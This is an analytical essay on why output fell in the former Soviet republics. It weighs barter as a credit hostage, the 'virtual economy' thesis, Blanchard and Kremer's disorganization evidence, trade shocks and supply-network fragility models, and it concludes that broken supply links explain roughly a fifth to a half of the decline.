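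If collecting the debt would cost more than 100 rubles, however, the supplier expects to receive nothing and refuses to deliver. Marin and Schnitzer argue that barter can then rescue the deal. Suppose the buyer promises to pay with goods that it could normally sell for a profit of 40 rubles. After signing the contract, the supplier can detect and block three out of four attempts to sell those goods to someone else. Cheating would then bring the buyer an expected profit of only 10 rubles, so it is willing to hand over the goods at a discount of up to 30. The supplier gains 30 rubles. The buyer gets an input worth 100, gives up 30 and has spent 60, which leaves it with 10.

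The promised goods act as a *hostage*, something the buyer will lose if it breaks its promise. Cash is a poor hostage because the buyer can spend it anywhere, while a pump made for one customer is hard to sell to anyone else.

### What 165 Ukrainian deals showed

Marin and Schnitzer tested this theory with interviews at 55 firms in Kyiv, Zaporizhzhia and Dnipropetrovsk in 1997. Each firm described three barter deals, which ranged in value from $10 to $5 million. *Barter in Transition Economies* (Marin, Kaufmann and Gorochowskij, 2000) used the same deals to compare several explanations of barter.

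A lack of cash was a very important reason for using barter in 87.5 percent of the deals. Firms expected faster payment in 72 percent and could use up goods in stock in 66 percent. Lower taxes mattered in fewer than 10 percent, although managers may not have wanted to admit avoiding tax.

The prices fit the theory in some respects. Suppliers of more complex inputs, which are harder to replace, charged more in barter than for cash. Buyers with larger arrears gave bigger discounts on the goods they paid with, as they would if they had to win over a wary supplier. But this effect was small, and buyers whose arrears were higher by 50 percent of output gave an extra discount of about 1 percent.

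The theory also predicts that output will hold up best at firms with moderate arrears and moderate barter, and it did. Firms that bartered 20 to 60 percent of their output grew faster than the Ukrainian economy, while those that bartered more or less than that did worse. But the results varied widely within each group. Most of the group sizes in the tables are multiples of three, which suggests that the researchers counted many firms three times, once for each deal. If so, the comparisons cover far fewer firms than the tables show.

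Other answers in the survey raise doubts about the hostage explanation. Firms gave the courts' inability to enforce their rights as a reason for barter in only 6 percent of the deals. In 46 percent, the two sides exchanged their goods at about the same time, so there was no loan to secure. The supplier delivered first and waited for payment in only 37 percent. The survey is much better evidence that firms lacked cash than that they used barter to guarantee credit.

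Marin and Schnitzer also argue that barter was common in the former Soviet Union and rare in Central Europe because Soviet supply links broke down more severely. A 20-country survey that Marin and colleagues report does not fit this pattern well. In 1999 barter made up about 24 percent of sales in Russia and Ukraine and less than 5 percent in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. But it made up only about 5 percent in Georgia and 3 percent in Armenia, where output had fallen further than in Russia, and Croatia had the highest share, at 33 percent.

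### The virtual economy

In their 1998 article *Russia's virtual economy*, Gaddy and Ickes argue that barter and arrears mainly helped firms hide their losses. Like Åslund, they believe that much of manufacturing destroyed value, and they think barter let everyone pretend otherwise.

Their main example is a factory that uses 100 rubles' worth of labor and 100 rubles' worth of fuel and materials to make a product worth 100 rubles. The factory says the product is worth 300 rubles and uses a third of it to pay each of its three creditors. For simplicity, the example assumes that the government taxes away all the value that firms appear to add.

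| Who receives a third of the product | Stated value (rubles) | Real value (rubles) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel supplier, which passes it on to the government as tax | 100 | 33 |
| Government, as the factory's own tax | 100 | 33 |
| Workers, after the factory sells it for cash | 100 | 33 |

The factory reports a profit of 100 rubles when it has lost 100. The fuel supplier accepts the inflated price because the tax office accepts it too. Workers need cash, not machine parts, so the factory still owes them 67 rubles. The government expects tax revenue of 200 rubles but gets goods worth only 67, so it falls behind on pensions. Accurate prices would reveal that the factory was bankrupt and force the government to cut its budget, which most of those involved want to avoid.

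Gaddy and Ickes cite a Russian government commission that found that the country's largest companies did 73 percent of their business without money. These companies paid 80 percent of the federal taxes they owed, but only 8 percent in cash. In Chelyabinsk, an industrial city in the Urals, construction firms that owed taxes offered to build a subway instead. The city got the subway project while local teachers and doctors went unpaid.

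In early 1998 the Russian tax service collected about 5 billion rubles more in cash, and unpaid wages rose by almost the same amount. Gaddy and Ickes think this happened because firms did not produce enough real value to pay everyone, but the same thing could have happened at a sound firm that was short of cash.

### Evidence that separates the two explanations

Marin and colleagues found no pattern of Ukrainian manufacturers overcharging energy and raw-material producers in barter deals, as would be expected if barter mainly hid subsidies to manufacturers. The side that started the deal as the seller tended to get the better terms, whatever its industry. When resource producers sold to manufacturers, according to Marin, the manufacturers ended up nearly 7 percent worse off than at cash prices. Gaddy and Ickes say that barter prices in Russia were two or three times too high, but the goods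 used as payment were priced above the cash price in only 11 percent of the Ukrainian deals.

This is good evidence against widespread overpricing in Ukraine, but it does not rule out hidden subsidies. Brookings' *Russia's Virtual Economy*, a later summary of the argument, describes the gas monopoly Gazprom as the main source of support because it supplied gas without being paid. A comparison of barter and cash prices would not show that support.

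Marin and colleagues also found that less productive firms did not barter more than others, and that private firms bartered about as much as state-owned ones. The productivity result is less useful because they measured productivity as the dollar value of output per worker, so a firm that overstated the value of its products would look more productive than it was.

The sudden decline of barter after the financial crisis of August 1998 fits the view that firms had bartered because they lacked cash. The ruble lost almost two-thirds of its real value by the end of that year, and exporters' ruble earnings soared. By February 2003, barter and other substitutes for money had fallen to less than 10 percent of industrial sales. Courts and contracts are unlikely to have improved quickly enough to explain the decline.

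Marin and colleagues had warned that putting more money into a barter economy could do harm, because buyers would lose the bargaining power they gained from having no cash. But Russian output grew as cash returned. The recovery does not support the warning, though it does not disprove it, because the cheaper ruble also helped domestic producers compete with imports.

In *The Virtual Economy and Economic Recovery in Russia*, Gaddy and Ickes (2001) reply that barter was only one way of moving value to loss-making firms, and that the subsidies continued after it declined. That is possible, but it makes barter poor evidence for their theory. Unpaid energy bills, closures and changes in how firms operated would be better tests.

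Research on Russian firms supports parts of both explanations. *Determinants of Barter in Russia* (2000), an IMF study based on a large survey, links barter to firms' cash shortages and arrears, but also finds that the state used tax and utility offsets to give firms hidden subsidies. It concludes that these arrangements discouraged firms from reorganizing. Guriev adds that barter could protect a firm's working capital from its creditors, and finds that more indebted firms were more likely to use it.

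Maurel and Brana's *Barter in Russia* separates firms by their financial condition. Sound firms that could not get bank loans used barter in place of short-term credit, while heavily indebted ones used it to put off costly changes. A shortage of cash therefore explains the rise and fall of barter better than hidden losses do. But barter also allowed failing factories to keep using up parts, even as it helped viable ones keep buying them.

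## How much of the fall broken supply links explain

Broken supply links probably account for about a third of the real fall in output in the former Soviet republics, but the evidence would also fit a fifth or a half. Failed bargains, blocked deliveries and unpaid bills all reduced output, as did cuts in arms orders, more expensive fuel and the loss of customers who no longer wanted Soviet goods. Economists have tried to separate these causes by comparing goods, firms and countries.

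### Did output of complex goods fall further?

If firms lost output because they could not agree with their partners, the losses should have been greatest for goods that need many different inputs. Blanchard and Kremer tested this with data on 159 goods in nine countries: Russia, Belarus, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan, Albania and Macedonia. The average good had figures for only two of the countries, which left about 310 observations. Output of the average good fell by 46 percent between 1992 and 1994, with 1991 as the starting year for Russia. (A note to their results gives 1990 to 1992 for the other eight countries, so the exact period is unclear.)

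To measure complexity, they used Russian data from 1990 on what each of about 100 sectors bought from the others:

complexity index = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Each s is one input's share of the sector's total inputs. A sector with a single input scores 0, one with two equal inputs scores 0.5, and one with ten equal inputs scores 0.9. Cotton products scored 0.19, bread 0.34, tractors and farm machinery 0.87, and medical equipment 0.94. A few scores look odd (logging ranks as more complex than railway equipment, for example), but Blanchard and Kremer chose not to adjust any by hand.

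They then estimated the equation

output growth = country effect + b × complexity + effects of other factors

The country effect covers anything that hit all of a country's goods equally, such as a war, so the coefficient b shows only whether complex goods did worse than simple ones in the same country. The other factors were whether the good was durable, how fast the sector's input costs rose between 1990 and 1992, and how far its 1990 price was from the world price. The table omits the price gap because it made almost no difference. The last column gives each coefficient multiplied by 0.16, the standard deviation of the complexity index across goods.

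| Other factors included | Coefficient on complexity | Standard error | Extra change in output for a good one standard deviation more complex (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −37.7 | 11.3 | −6.0 |
| Durability | −22.4 | 11.9 | −3.6 |
| Input costs | −56.1 | 11.1 | −9.0 |
| Durability and input costs | −43.2 | 12.0 | −6.9 |

Blanchard and Kremer summarize the effect as roughly 3 points when they include durability and 5 to 8 points when they do not. Their coefficients imply slightly larger effects, and the 3-point figure does not reflect the larger estimate they get when they include both durability and input costs.

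The result is weakest when durability is the only added factor. The coefficient is then 1.89 times its standard error, just short of the 1.96 required by the usual 5 percent test, and its 95 percent range, from −46 to +1, narrowly includes zero. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the 310 observations are not fully independent. Every good in a sector has the same complexity score, and some goods appear in several countries.

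Complex goods tend to be durable, and people put off buying durable goods in any recession. Output of durable goods fell by 12 to 16 points more than output of other goods in these estimates. Blanchard and Kremer could classify goods only as durable or not, so the complexity coefficient may still include some of the effect of weak demand.

Other errors probably make the coefficient too small. The index counts the sectors a firm buys from, but the theory is about suppliers the firm cannot replace. A pump maker that needs five special castings, each from a different foundry, is counted as having only one input. A firm that buys paper, paint and fuel from ordinary sellers is counted as more complex, though it could replace any of those sellers.

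Textiles show both problems. Russian light industry shrank far more than civilian machine-building, yet most textile sectors had lower complexity scores than most kinds of machinery. Weak demand and foreign competition are obvious explanations, but a cotton mill also cannot run without cotton, which the Soviet Union grew mainly in Central Asia. The mill scores low on the index because it depends so heavily on that one input.

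### From a gap between goods to a share of the fall

The effect of 3 to 9 points measures only the gap between one good and a somewhat more complex one. Disorganization could have reduced the output of both, so it could account for more than 3 to 9 points of the average 46 percent fall.

A rough estimate of disorganization's share of the fall assumes that it did no harm to cotton products, which had the lowest complexity score, and that the damage rose steadily with complexity. The average good scored 0.72, which is 0.53 above cotton products. On these assumptions, disorganization would account for 12 points of the average fall (26 percent) with the smallest coefficient in the table, 20 points (43 percent) with the coefficient estimated without other factors, and 30 points (64 percent) with the largest.

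These shares are too low if cotton mills also lost suppliers, as seems likely, and too high if complex goods did badly for other reasons, such as poor quality. The comparison of goods therefore suggests that disorganization mattered, but it provides little evidence of how much.

### What managers reported

Surveys of managers offer more direct evidence. A regular Russian survey covered about 500 industrial firms, and 30 to 40 percent replied. Managers could name more than one limit on their production.

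| Year | Materials (percent of firms) | Demand | Finance | Labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 82 | 4 | 18 | 28 |
| 1992 | 46 | 51 | 45 | 8 |
| 1993 | 23 | 41 | 62 | 6 |
| 1994 | 19 | 48 | 64 | 5 |
| 1995 | 22 | 47 | 64 | 8 |

Russian output was already falling in 1991, when most firms lacked materials and hardly any lacked customers, so lost demand cannot explain much of the first stage of the collapse. But 1991 was also the last year of general price controls, which cause shortages even when suppliers and buyers can bargain easily. The share of firms short of materials fell by almost half in the year after the government freed prices. By 1994 it was below a fifth, while output was still falling.

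Russian statistics on lost working time suggest a minimum for the damage from broken supply links. Firms lost about 10 percent of their working hours to complete stoppages of production in 1992 and 1993, 18 percent in 1994 and 7 percent in early 1995. Managers blamed a lack of materials for 35 to 53 percent of this lost time, or about 4 percent of all working hours in most years and 6 percent in 1994. Until 1995, firms lost somewhat more time to a lack of demand than to a lack of materials.

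The four to six percent of working hours lost equals between a tenth and a quarter of the real fall in Russian output, which was somewhere between 26 and 40 percent. The true loss must have been larger, because the figures for hours count a plant running at half speed as open and leave out workers who had already lost their jobs.

Shortages of materials were much less common in Central Europe. In surveys from 1992 or 1993 to early 1996, only 3 to 11 percent of Czech, Hungarian and Polish manufacturers reported them, about the same as in Western Europe. These surveys missed the first years of reform, but an earlier Polish survey found that shortages eased quickly. The share of firms held back by a lack of supplies or workers fell from 62 percent in October 1989 to 37 percent in January 1990, when the government freed most prices, and to 10 percent by April. In Latvia and Lithuania, 13 to 43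 percent of firms still reported shortages of materials from 1993 to 1996.

Shortages were worst in Kyrgyzstan. In a 1993 survey, the share of firms that named shortages of materials as their main problem ranged from 26 percent among makers of cement, glass and similar products to 63 percent in wood and paper. These figures are more striking than the Russian ones because each firm could name only one main problem. More firms named shortages than weak demand in every industry group except cement and glass.

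The Kyrgyz answers fit the theory less well when compared by industry. Glass, cement and ceramics are among the most complex products in the Russian data, yet the Kyrgyz firms that make them reported the fewest shortages. Food processing is mostly simple, but 57 percent of its firms named materials as their main problem. Industries that used more foreign materials did not report more shortages either. Blanchard and Kremer conclude that the shortages came mainly from disorganization inside Kyrgyzstan rather than from the loss of trade with other republics. The evidence for this is weak, because the survey results cover only six broad industry groups, and a domestic supplier may have failed because it could not get an imported part.

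It is also unclear what managers meant by a shortage. Some may have been unable to find a material at any price, while others may have been unable to pay for it or shocked by its price. Prices in Kyrgyzstan were rising by 23 percent a month in 1993, and inflation that fast disrupts trade by itself. Falling output can also cause shortages, because a supplier that closes for lack of orders leaves its remaining customers without parts. The surveys are therefore good evidence that supply problems were much more common in the former Soviet Union than in Central Europe, but weak evidence about the causes.

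### Old firms, new firms and foreign suppliers

If the problem was that planners had tied firms to particular partners, it should have hurt old firms more than new ones, which could choose their own. Konings and Walsh (1999), in *Disorganization in the process of transition*, found this pattern among 300 Ukrainian firms. Disorganization held back employment and productivity growth in firms that had existed under planning, but not in new private firms. The effect was strongest in old firms with the most outdated equipment, possibly because old machines need particular spare parts and materials that fewer suppliers can provide.

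This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because a general lack of demand or credit would probably have hurt new firms too. But new firms may have avoided industries with complicated supply chains. If so, the comparison reflects where people chose to start businesses as well as how old supply links affected existing ones.

*Employment dynamics of newly established and traditional firms* (Konings and Walsh, 1999) compared 150 Russian firms with the 300 Ukrainian ones and found that disorganization reduced employment in Ukraine but not in Russia. Konings and Walsh attribute the difference to the nature and timing of restructuring in the two countries. The finding fits the Russian surveys, in which shortages of materials became much less common after 1992. Russian firms could also search a far larger country for new suppliers without crossing a border.

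*Disorganisation or Self-Organisation?*, a study of firm-level data, documents how business associations formed early in the transition to help members coordinate production and trade. Any estimate based on actual output therefore measures the damage from broken supply links that remained after firms had repaired some of it.

*Extending the economics of disorganization* (2001) repeats Blanchard and Kremer's test for Ukraine and Kazakhstan. As in their work, output at first appeared to fall more in sectors with longer and more complex domestic supply chains. But when the analysis also included the complexity of each sector's trade with the CIS and with the rest of the world, complex trade with countries outside the CIS was the significant factor. The study concludes that the end of the CMEA, the Soviet trade bloc, and the need to pay in hard currency mattered at least as much as the breakdown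 of domestic links.

This is surprising, since the republics had traded mostly with each other. But even a small amount of trade can be hard to replace, as with the East German spare parts that the Kostroma farm needed. Sectors with many domestic suppliers may also have had many foreign ones, so the effects are hard to separate. Even if the 2001 study is right, its result still supports the importance of broken supply links, but it changes which links mattered most and points to payment problems more than to failed bargains between neighbors.

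### Estimates of the trade shock

Losing a foreign market can reduce output even if every supplier still delivers. *Costing-out the Big Bang* (Avanesyan and Freinkman, 2003) estimated how much the loss of Soviet prices and markets would have reduced Armenia's GDP, using a 110-sector model based on data from 1987, the last normal year before the 1988 earthquake.

In 1987, Armenia's imports exceeded its exports by 1.7 percent of GDP at Soviet prices. At world prices the gap was 18.5 percent, because Armenia had been buying cheap fuel and materials and selling expensive manufactured goods. After independence, the country could not borrow enough to cover such a gap, so it had to cut imports and spending.

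Next they assumed that Armenia's exports fell in proportion to Russian imports from the former Soviet republics, a drop of about four-fifths. Finally, they estimated how far the lost income would reduce spending inside Armenia, and so the sales of other firms. Including this effect made the total losses about twice the direct losses.

| Armenia's GDP as a percentage of its 1987 level | |
|---|---|
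| After the change to world prices | 65 |
| After the loss of export markets as well | 14 |
| After a shift in what Armenians bought | 15 |
| With foreign aid and credit | 30 |
| Actual low point, 1993 | 41 |

The model predicts a larger fall in output than actually occurred, even though it includes no failed bargains. Avanesyan and Freinkman argue that actual output held up better because market reforms gave people reasons to use resources well. That is possible, but the gap also reflects errors in the model. It fixes the amount of each input per unit of output, so its firms cannot save fuel or replace one material with another. If real firms did either, output would fall less than the model predicts, with or without reform.

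The export losses also had several causes. Russian imports from other republics fell partly because Russians wanted fewer goods, but also because of export limits, blocked payments and factories that had run out of parts. Avanesyan and Freinkman treat the whole fall as lost demand, so they include some losses that broken supply links caused. Armenia also had a war and a blockade, so the actual low point is a poor test of the model.

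*Foreign Trade in Eastern Europe's Transition* (Rodrik 1994) divides the Soviet trade shock to three Central European countries into two losses and one gain. Export prices fell relative to import prices, and exporters lost sales to Soviet buyers, who had paid about twice as much as Western buyers for the same manufactured goods. The countries gained by no longer subsidizing imported fuel. Polish users, for example, had been paying less than $3 for a barrel of Soviet oil that cost the country about $22.

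The total direct loss from the Soviet trade shock was about 3.5 percent of GDP in Poland and between 7 and 8 percent in Hungary and Czechoslovakia. People who lost income then spent less, which reduced output further. With this effect included, *Making Sense of the Soviet Trade Shock in Eastern Europe* (Rodrik, 1992) attributes to the shock all of Hungary's decline in output, about 60 percent of Czechoslovakia's, and between a quarter and a third of Poland's.

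Rodrik calls the numbers shaky, and estimates of the individual parts differ widely. He puts Hungary's loss from worse export and import prices at $0.9 billion. Oblath and Tarr interviewed the firms involved and estimated it at $1.7 billion in *The terms-of-trade effects from the elimination of state trading* (1992). The loss is hard to measure partly because a lower price on goods a firm no longer sells could count as either a price loss or a lost sale.

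A comparison within Czechoslovakia supports the view that Soviet trade mattered. Relative to household income, Slovakia imported about two and a half times as much from the Soviet Union as the Czech part of the country did, and exported about 40 percent more to it. By August 1991, industrial output was 34 percent lower than a year earlier in Slovakia and 28 percent lower in the Czech part. Unemployment was 8.7 percent in Slovakia and 3.4 percent in the Czech part. The two regions differed in other ways, but they had the same currency, government and reform program.

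Central European manufacturers soon reported few shortages of materials, so most of the damage there from the collapse of Soviet trade probably came from lost income and sales. That collapse was therefore a different shock from the breakdown of production chains, and the former Soviet republics suffered both.

### Do cross-border ties explain which countries fell furthest?

Linn argues that the size of each country's fall fits the breakup of the Soviet economy. Small, landlocked republics that depended heavily on the others did worst, and Central European countries, which were less tied to the Soviet system, did best. Albania, which had been isolated even from its neighbors, had a much milder recession than Georgia or Kyrgyzstan.

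The pattern is weaker within the former Soviet Union. Estonia and Belarus depended far more than Russia on trade with other republics, yet official output fell less in both than in Russia.

Broken supply links could still be a major cause, since most of a Russian factory's suppliers were in Russia, and links could fail without a border between the firms. But dependence on other republics is not enough to predict how far output fell. Suesse finds that withheld trade explains up to 30 percent of the differences in growth between republics, so other causes could account for most of them.

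### Lost demand and tight credit

By 1992 about half of Russian firms said they lacked customers, and the figure stayed close to that level. The large fall in durable goods and the collapse of light industry also point to weak demand. Weak demand was probably at least as important as missing materials from 1992 on, though not in 1991.

A supply failure at one firm can look like weak demand to another. When the hay-baler factory in Bishkek ran short of compressor parts, it also needed fewer wheels and frames. A manager at the wheel plant would have told a survey that demand was insufficient, even though farms might still have wanted balers. The surveys can therefore understate how much damage began with a missing part. They can also overstate it, since a parts maker may close because its customers' products do not sell.

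From 1993, lack of money was the most common complaint among Russian firms, and 62 percent named it that year. Finland can be used to study the effects of credit and trade separately from the end of central planning. It was a market economy with working courts, but it traded heavily with the Soviet Union and lost much of that trade in 1991. From 1991 to 1993 it had the deepest recession in any industrialized country since the 1930s.

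Gorodnichenko, Mendoza and Tesar (2012), in *The Finnish Great Depression*, conclude that the trade collapse was a major cause. Gulan, Haavio and Kilponen (2019), in *Can Large Trade Shocks Cause Crises?*, find a smaller role. They estimate that the lost trade had a moderate direct effect but also made credit much tighter, which reduced output further. Even together, these effects explain only part of the depression in their estimates, and they trace the crisis mainly to an overheated financial sector that had begun to fail in 1989.

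Both studies show that an economy can have a severe recession without broken production chains. Gulan and colleagues also show why one cannot simply subtract the effect of credit from that of trade, since losing customers made it harder for Finnish firms to borrow. Russian firms had even less protection, because few could get bank loans and many of their customers did not pay. Tight credit probably explains much of why Russian output kept falling after 1992. It explains less of the first fall, since only 18 percent of firms complained about finance in 1991.

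### Better use of resources

Some economists have argued that output fell because workers and firms were searching for better uses of their time and equipment, and that official statistics would leave out much of the value of what they were learning. There is some evidence that this kind of change happened. J. David Brown and John Earle used industrial censuses from 1985 to 2000 to follow jobs in Russian and Ukrainian firms. They found that very few jobs moved between firms in Soviet Russia, and that these moves had little to do with which firms were more productive. After liberalization, more jobs moved and the moves did more to raise productivity.

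But jobs can move to better firms while total output falls for other reasons. If a successful search for better uses had caused most of the decline, new firms should also have grown much faster than old ones. Konings and Walsh did not find this in their Russian and Ukrainian sample, although studies of Central and Eastern Europe did. Blanchard and Kremer add that the search explanation does not obviously explain why output fell in the Soviet Union but rose in China.

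They describe another version as perhaps the most widely accepted account of the decline. In this version, firms cut jobs because workers or politicians would not accept how far some wages had to fall to keep everyone employed while the economy changed. This may explain some unemployment, but not why firms with workers and orders could not get materials.

### Arms cuts, dearer inputs and cheap oil

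Cuts in arms orders could account for a large part of the fall in Russia's output. Taken literally, Åslund's estimates of Soviet and Russian military spending imply a loss of more than 20 percent of the original GDP, not far below the lowest estimate of Russia's entire real decline. The actual effect must have been smaller, because the military budget also paid soldiers, and some workers and materials moved to civilian production.

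Arms factories also bought civilian goods, such as steel and electronics, so cuts in military orders hurt other industries. Avanesyan and Freinkman assume, without measuring it, that falling military orders caused half of Armenia's loss of machinery exports, which would be more than a fifth of its total export loss. Arms cuts explain little of the steep falls in clothing and food processing. A tank factory that lost its orders also had to find new customers and suppliers before it could make tractors, which was very difficult in the early 1990s.

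Rising input costs clearly reduced output. Blanchard and Kremer estimate that a sector whose costs rose one standard deviation faster than average lost about 10 extra points of output, a larger effect than that of complexity. The end of cheap Soviet fuel and materials must therefore be part of any explanation.

The switch to world prices cannot explain the whole fall in output. Avanesyan and Freinkman ranked republics by how much their industry stood to lose from world prices, giving higher scores to those that made machines, clothes and food instead of fuel and metals. Estonia scored 1.81 and Kazakhstan 0.28, the lowest score in their table. Kazakhstan was therefore well placed to gain from world prices, yet its official output fell slightly more than Estonia's.

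Cheap oil is a separate explanation, since oil was a major Soviet export. Linn argues that economists have paid too little attention to the fall in oil prices and production, and that this fall helped defeat Gorbachev's reforms and contributed to Russia's collapse. This fits the Soviet government's growing deficit and Russia's financial crisis in 1998. But low world prices should have helped countries that imported oil, such as Ukraine and Moldova, yet their output fell further than Russia's. Falling oil revenue may have weakened the government that held the supply system together, but it does not explain most of the damage after that system failed.

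### What share can be defended?

Linn cites a claim that broken economic ties caused one-third of the fall in production. The claim comes from unnamed economists cited in a 2002 Russian-language work, so it is not strong evidence by itself.

Other evidence suggests a share of similar size. The most conservative result in the comparison of goods implies about a quarter. Gros estimated that better payment arrangements between the new countries might have prevented a fifth to a quarter of the fall, but his estimate excludes links that broke within each country. Lost working hours in Russia imply that broken links explain at least a tenth of the fall there.

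A comparison with Eastern Europe suggests that broken supply links explain at most about half of the fall in output in the former Soviet republics. Eastern European countries also freed their prices, lost Soviet markets and closed bad factories, but on average their output fell only about half as much. If those shared shocks would have done the same damage in the republics, they explain about half of the fall there. Broken supply links account for only part of the other half, because the republics also went through wars, made deeper arms cuts and lost cheap fuel. This limit is rough, because some Eastern European firms also lost suppliers and the shared shocks were not equally large everywhere.

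A reasonable estimate is that broken supply links explain a fifth to a half of the real fall in output across the former Soviet Union, if broken links include failed bargains, blocked deliveries and failed payments. A third of that fall would be 10 to 13 percent of the region's 1989 output. The share was probably higher in 1991 and 1992 than later, and higher in Kyrgyzstan than in Russia.

Better data would narrow this range but would not produce a single correct way to divide the fall among its causes. Linn points out that the reforms and the breakup happened together, that some of the lost production was worthless, and that nobody has a good way to add up losses from transport, payments, power grids and trade barriers. More fundamentally, the causes depended on one another. In Avanesyan and Freinkman's model of Armenia, the change in prices removes 35 percent of GDP and the loss of markets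 then removes another 51 percent. They calculated the second figure after the first, so part of the damage that both shocks caused could be attributed to either one.

The same problem arises within one factory. Suppose it has no cash to buy a part, and its supplier would refuse to deliver even if the factory could pay. Giving the factory cash would not by itself restart production, and neither would persuading the supplier, so one could blame either obstacle for all of the lost output or for none of it.

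## Why joint failures can do more damage than separate ones

When two suppliers can replace each other, losing both is far worse than losing either one, because the factory then has no substitute. Joint failures do no extra damage when either problem would have stopped the factory by itself. The total damage from the Soviet breakup therefore depended partly on which losses coincided. Most research on joint failures concerns market economies, but the same logic applies to any network of suppliers.

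### A product with 20 inputs

Suppose a product needs 20 inputs, and each supplier has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given month. If each input has one supplier and the failures are unrelated, the factory gets all 20 inputs that month with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36.

A second supplier for each input makes the factory much more likely to get everything it needs. If the two suppliers fail independently, both fail with probability 0.05², or 0.0025, and the factory gets all its inputs with probability 0.9975²⁰, or 0.95. But if both suppliers rely on the same railway or bank and always fail together, the second one doesn't help, and the probability falls back to 0.36.

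| Suppliers of each input | How failures are related | Chance that the factory gets all 20 inputs, percent |
|---|---|---|
| One | Unrelated | 36 |
| Two | Unrelated | 95 |
| Two | A shared cause stops both 1 percent of the time | 79 |
| Two | Both always fail together | 36 |
| One | All 20 suppliers always fail together | 95 |

In the third row, each supplier still fails 5 percent of the time, but a small shared risk removes more than a quarter of the benefit of having a second supplier.

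The last row shows that shared risks can also limit the damage. If all 20 suppliers fail in the same month, the factory loses that month but runs in the others. Joint failures are most harmful when they affect suppliers that could have replaced each other, and less harmful when they affect suppliers of different essential parts, because the losses overlap.

### The same shortage in the short run and the long run

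The damage from a missing input also depends on how much time firms have to adjust. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization*, use computer chips as an example. Buyers spend about $500 billion a year on chips, and the final goods that contain them or need them in production are worth about $5 trillion.

Suppose chip makers become 5 percent less productive. In the long run, the economy can move workers and materials into chip production to make up the shortfall, so the loss is roughly the extra cost of making the chips, which is 5 percent of $500 billion, or $25 billion. In the short run, no one can make up the shortfall, and a car missing even a cheap chip can't be finished. A 5 percent shortage can therefore stop 5 percent of the production that depends on chips, a loss of $250 billion.

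The long-run calculation is an application of *Hulten's theorem*, a 1978 result in economics. The two rules are

long-run loss ≈ fall in productivity × spending on the input

short-run loss ≤ shortage × value of all final goods that depend on the input

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. Elliott and Jackson's short-run rule gives an upper limit on the loss of output. Output falls by less than this limit if some firms have other suppliers or can make the same product from different inputs. The loss reaches the limit if the shortage affects every maker of an input and all producers of each good need the same inputs.

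Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, made a similar argument about electricity in *IMF Fourteenth Annual Research Conference in Honor of Stanley Fischer* (2013), where he compared the 2008 financial crisis to a power failure. He said that without electricity "there wasn't really going to be much economy", though he imagined economists explaining that losing 80 percent of it could not reduce output by much more than 3 percent because electricity was only 4 percent of the economy.

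Multiplying an input's share of spending by the fraction lost does not work for a loss as large as 80 percent of a country's electricity. With electricity at 4 percent of spending, that method gives a 3.2 percent fall in output. If firms could substitute other inputs and always spent the same share of their costs on electricity, the fall would be about 6 percent. If every product needed electricity in a fixed proportion, it would be 80 percent. Summers's example is a thought experiment, but it shows why an input's share of spending is a poor guide to the damage from losing it suddenly.

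Elliott and Jackson also describe a *medium run*, in which workers stay where they are but prices and deliveries can change. Scarce chips then go to the buyers who value them most. The loss falls between the short-run and long-run figures, depending on how much a chip's value varies between uses.

Before 1992, the Soviet economy was closer to the short-run case because most official prices were fixed and firms knew few other suppliers. Freeing prices moved it toward the medium-run case, but only where buyers and sellers could find each other, agree on terms and pay.

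### Supply loops and specialized plants

A shortage of an input can end up hurting the firms that supply it. Suppose a steel mill buys half its coal from a northern mine and half from a southern one, and both mines need the mill's steel. A flood cuts the northern mine's output by 10 percent.

The mill now has 5 percent less coal, so it makes 5 percent less steel. The southern mine gets less steel and produces 5 percent less coal, which leaves the mill with 7.5 percent less coal than before the flood. With each further round the loss grows, to 8.75 percent, then 9.4, approaching 10. The southern mine was never flooded, but as a second supplier it has protected the mill only briefly.

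Elliott and Jackson use the same step-by-step method to trace shortages through a whole economy. At each step, a firm's output falls in proportion to its scarcest input, and the firm cuts deliveries to all its customers by the same percentage. The calculation ends when no firm has to cut its output further.

They also find that specialization makes disruptions rarer but larger. If four plants each make a quarter of a product and each has a 2 percent chance of a fire in a given year, the chance of at least one fire is about 8 percent, but a single fire stops a quarter of production. If one plant makes everything, the chance of a fire is 2 percent, but a fire stops all production.

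In one model, countries specialize when transport becomes cheap enough. Soviet planners imposed similar specialization by subsidizing freight and assigning many kinds of machine to a single plant each.

### How slightly weaker links can stop complex production

Elliott and Jackson start with a shortage of particular goods. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2021) shows that complex production can collapse suddenly when every supply relationship becomes a little less reliable, perhaps because courts work badly or credit is harder to get. This can happen even when firms have several suppliers for each input.

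In their model, a firm can produce only if it gets every essential input from at least one supplier. Each supplier must be able to produce, and the link between the two firms must work. If a firm needs m inputs and has n possible suppliers for each, then

chance that the firm can produce = (1 − (1 − xr)ⁿ)ᵐ

Here x is the chance that a link works, and r is the chance that a supplier can produce. Since suppliers also need suppliers, r depends on how well links worked at every earlier stage. Each stage is a step that needs customized parts. Before the first stage, firms can use ordinary goods that are always available. The next table applies the formula to firms that need two inputs and have two possible suppliers for each.

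| Chance that each link works, percent | Firms able to produce after 1 stage, percent | After 5 stages | After 10 stages | With no limit on stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 98 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| 85 | 96 | 90 | 87 | 86 |
| 80 | 92 | 74 | 42 | 0 |
| 75 | 88 | 47 | Under 1 | 0 |

When links work 90 percent of the time, second suppliers make up for almost all the failures, no matter how many stages production has. At 80 percent, second suppliers can't make up for the losses, and production falls further at each stage. With no limit on the number of stages, the tipping point is about 84.4 percent. At that level 79 percent of firms can produce, but if links become slightly less reliable, none can.

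In a real economy, the drop would be steep but not vertical, because supply chains have a limited number of customized stages. For example, lowering the reliability of links from 85 to 80 percent barely changes the share of firms able to produce after one stage, but after ten stages it cuts that share from 87 to 42 percent.

The collapse also requires production to be complex. If each firm needs only one customized input, output falls steeply as links weaken but never drops suddenly. The tipping point also disappears if firms can buy from any supplier able to produce on an open market, which former Soviet firms lacked. In such a market, with links that work 80 percent of the time, 92 percent of firms could produce, no matter how many stages came before.

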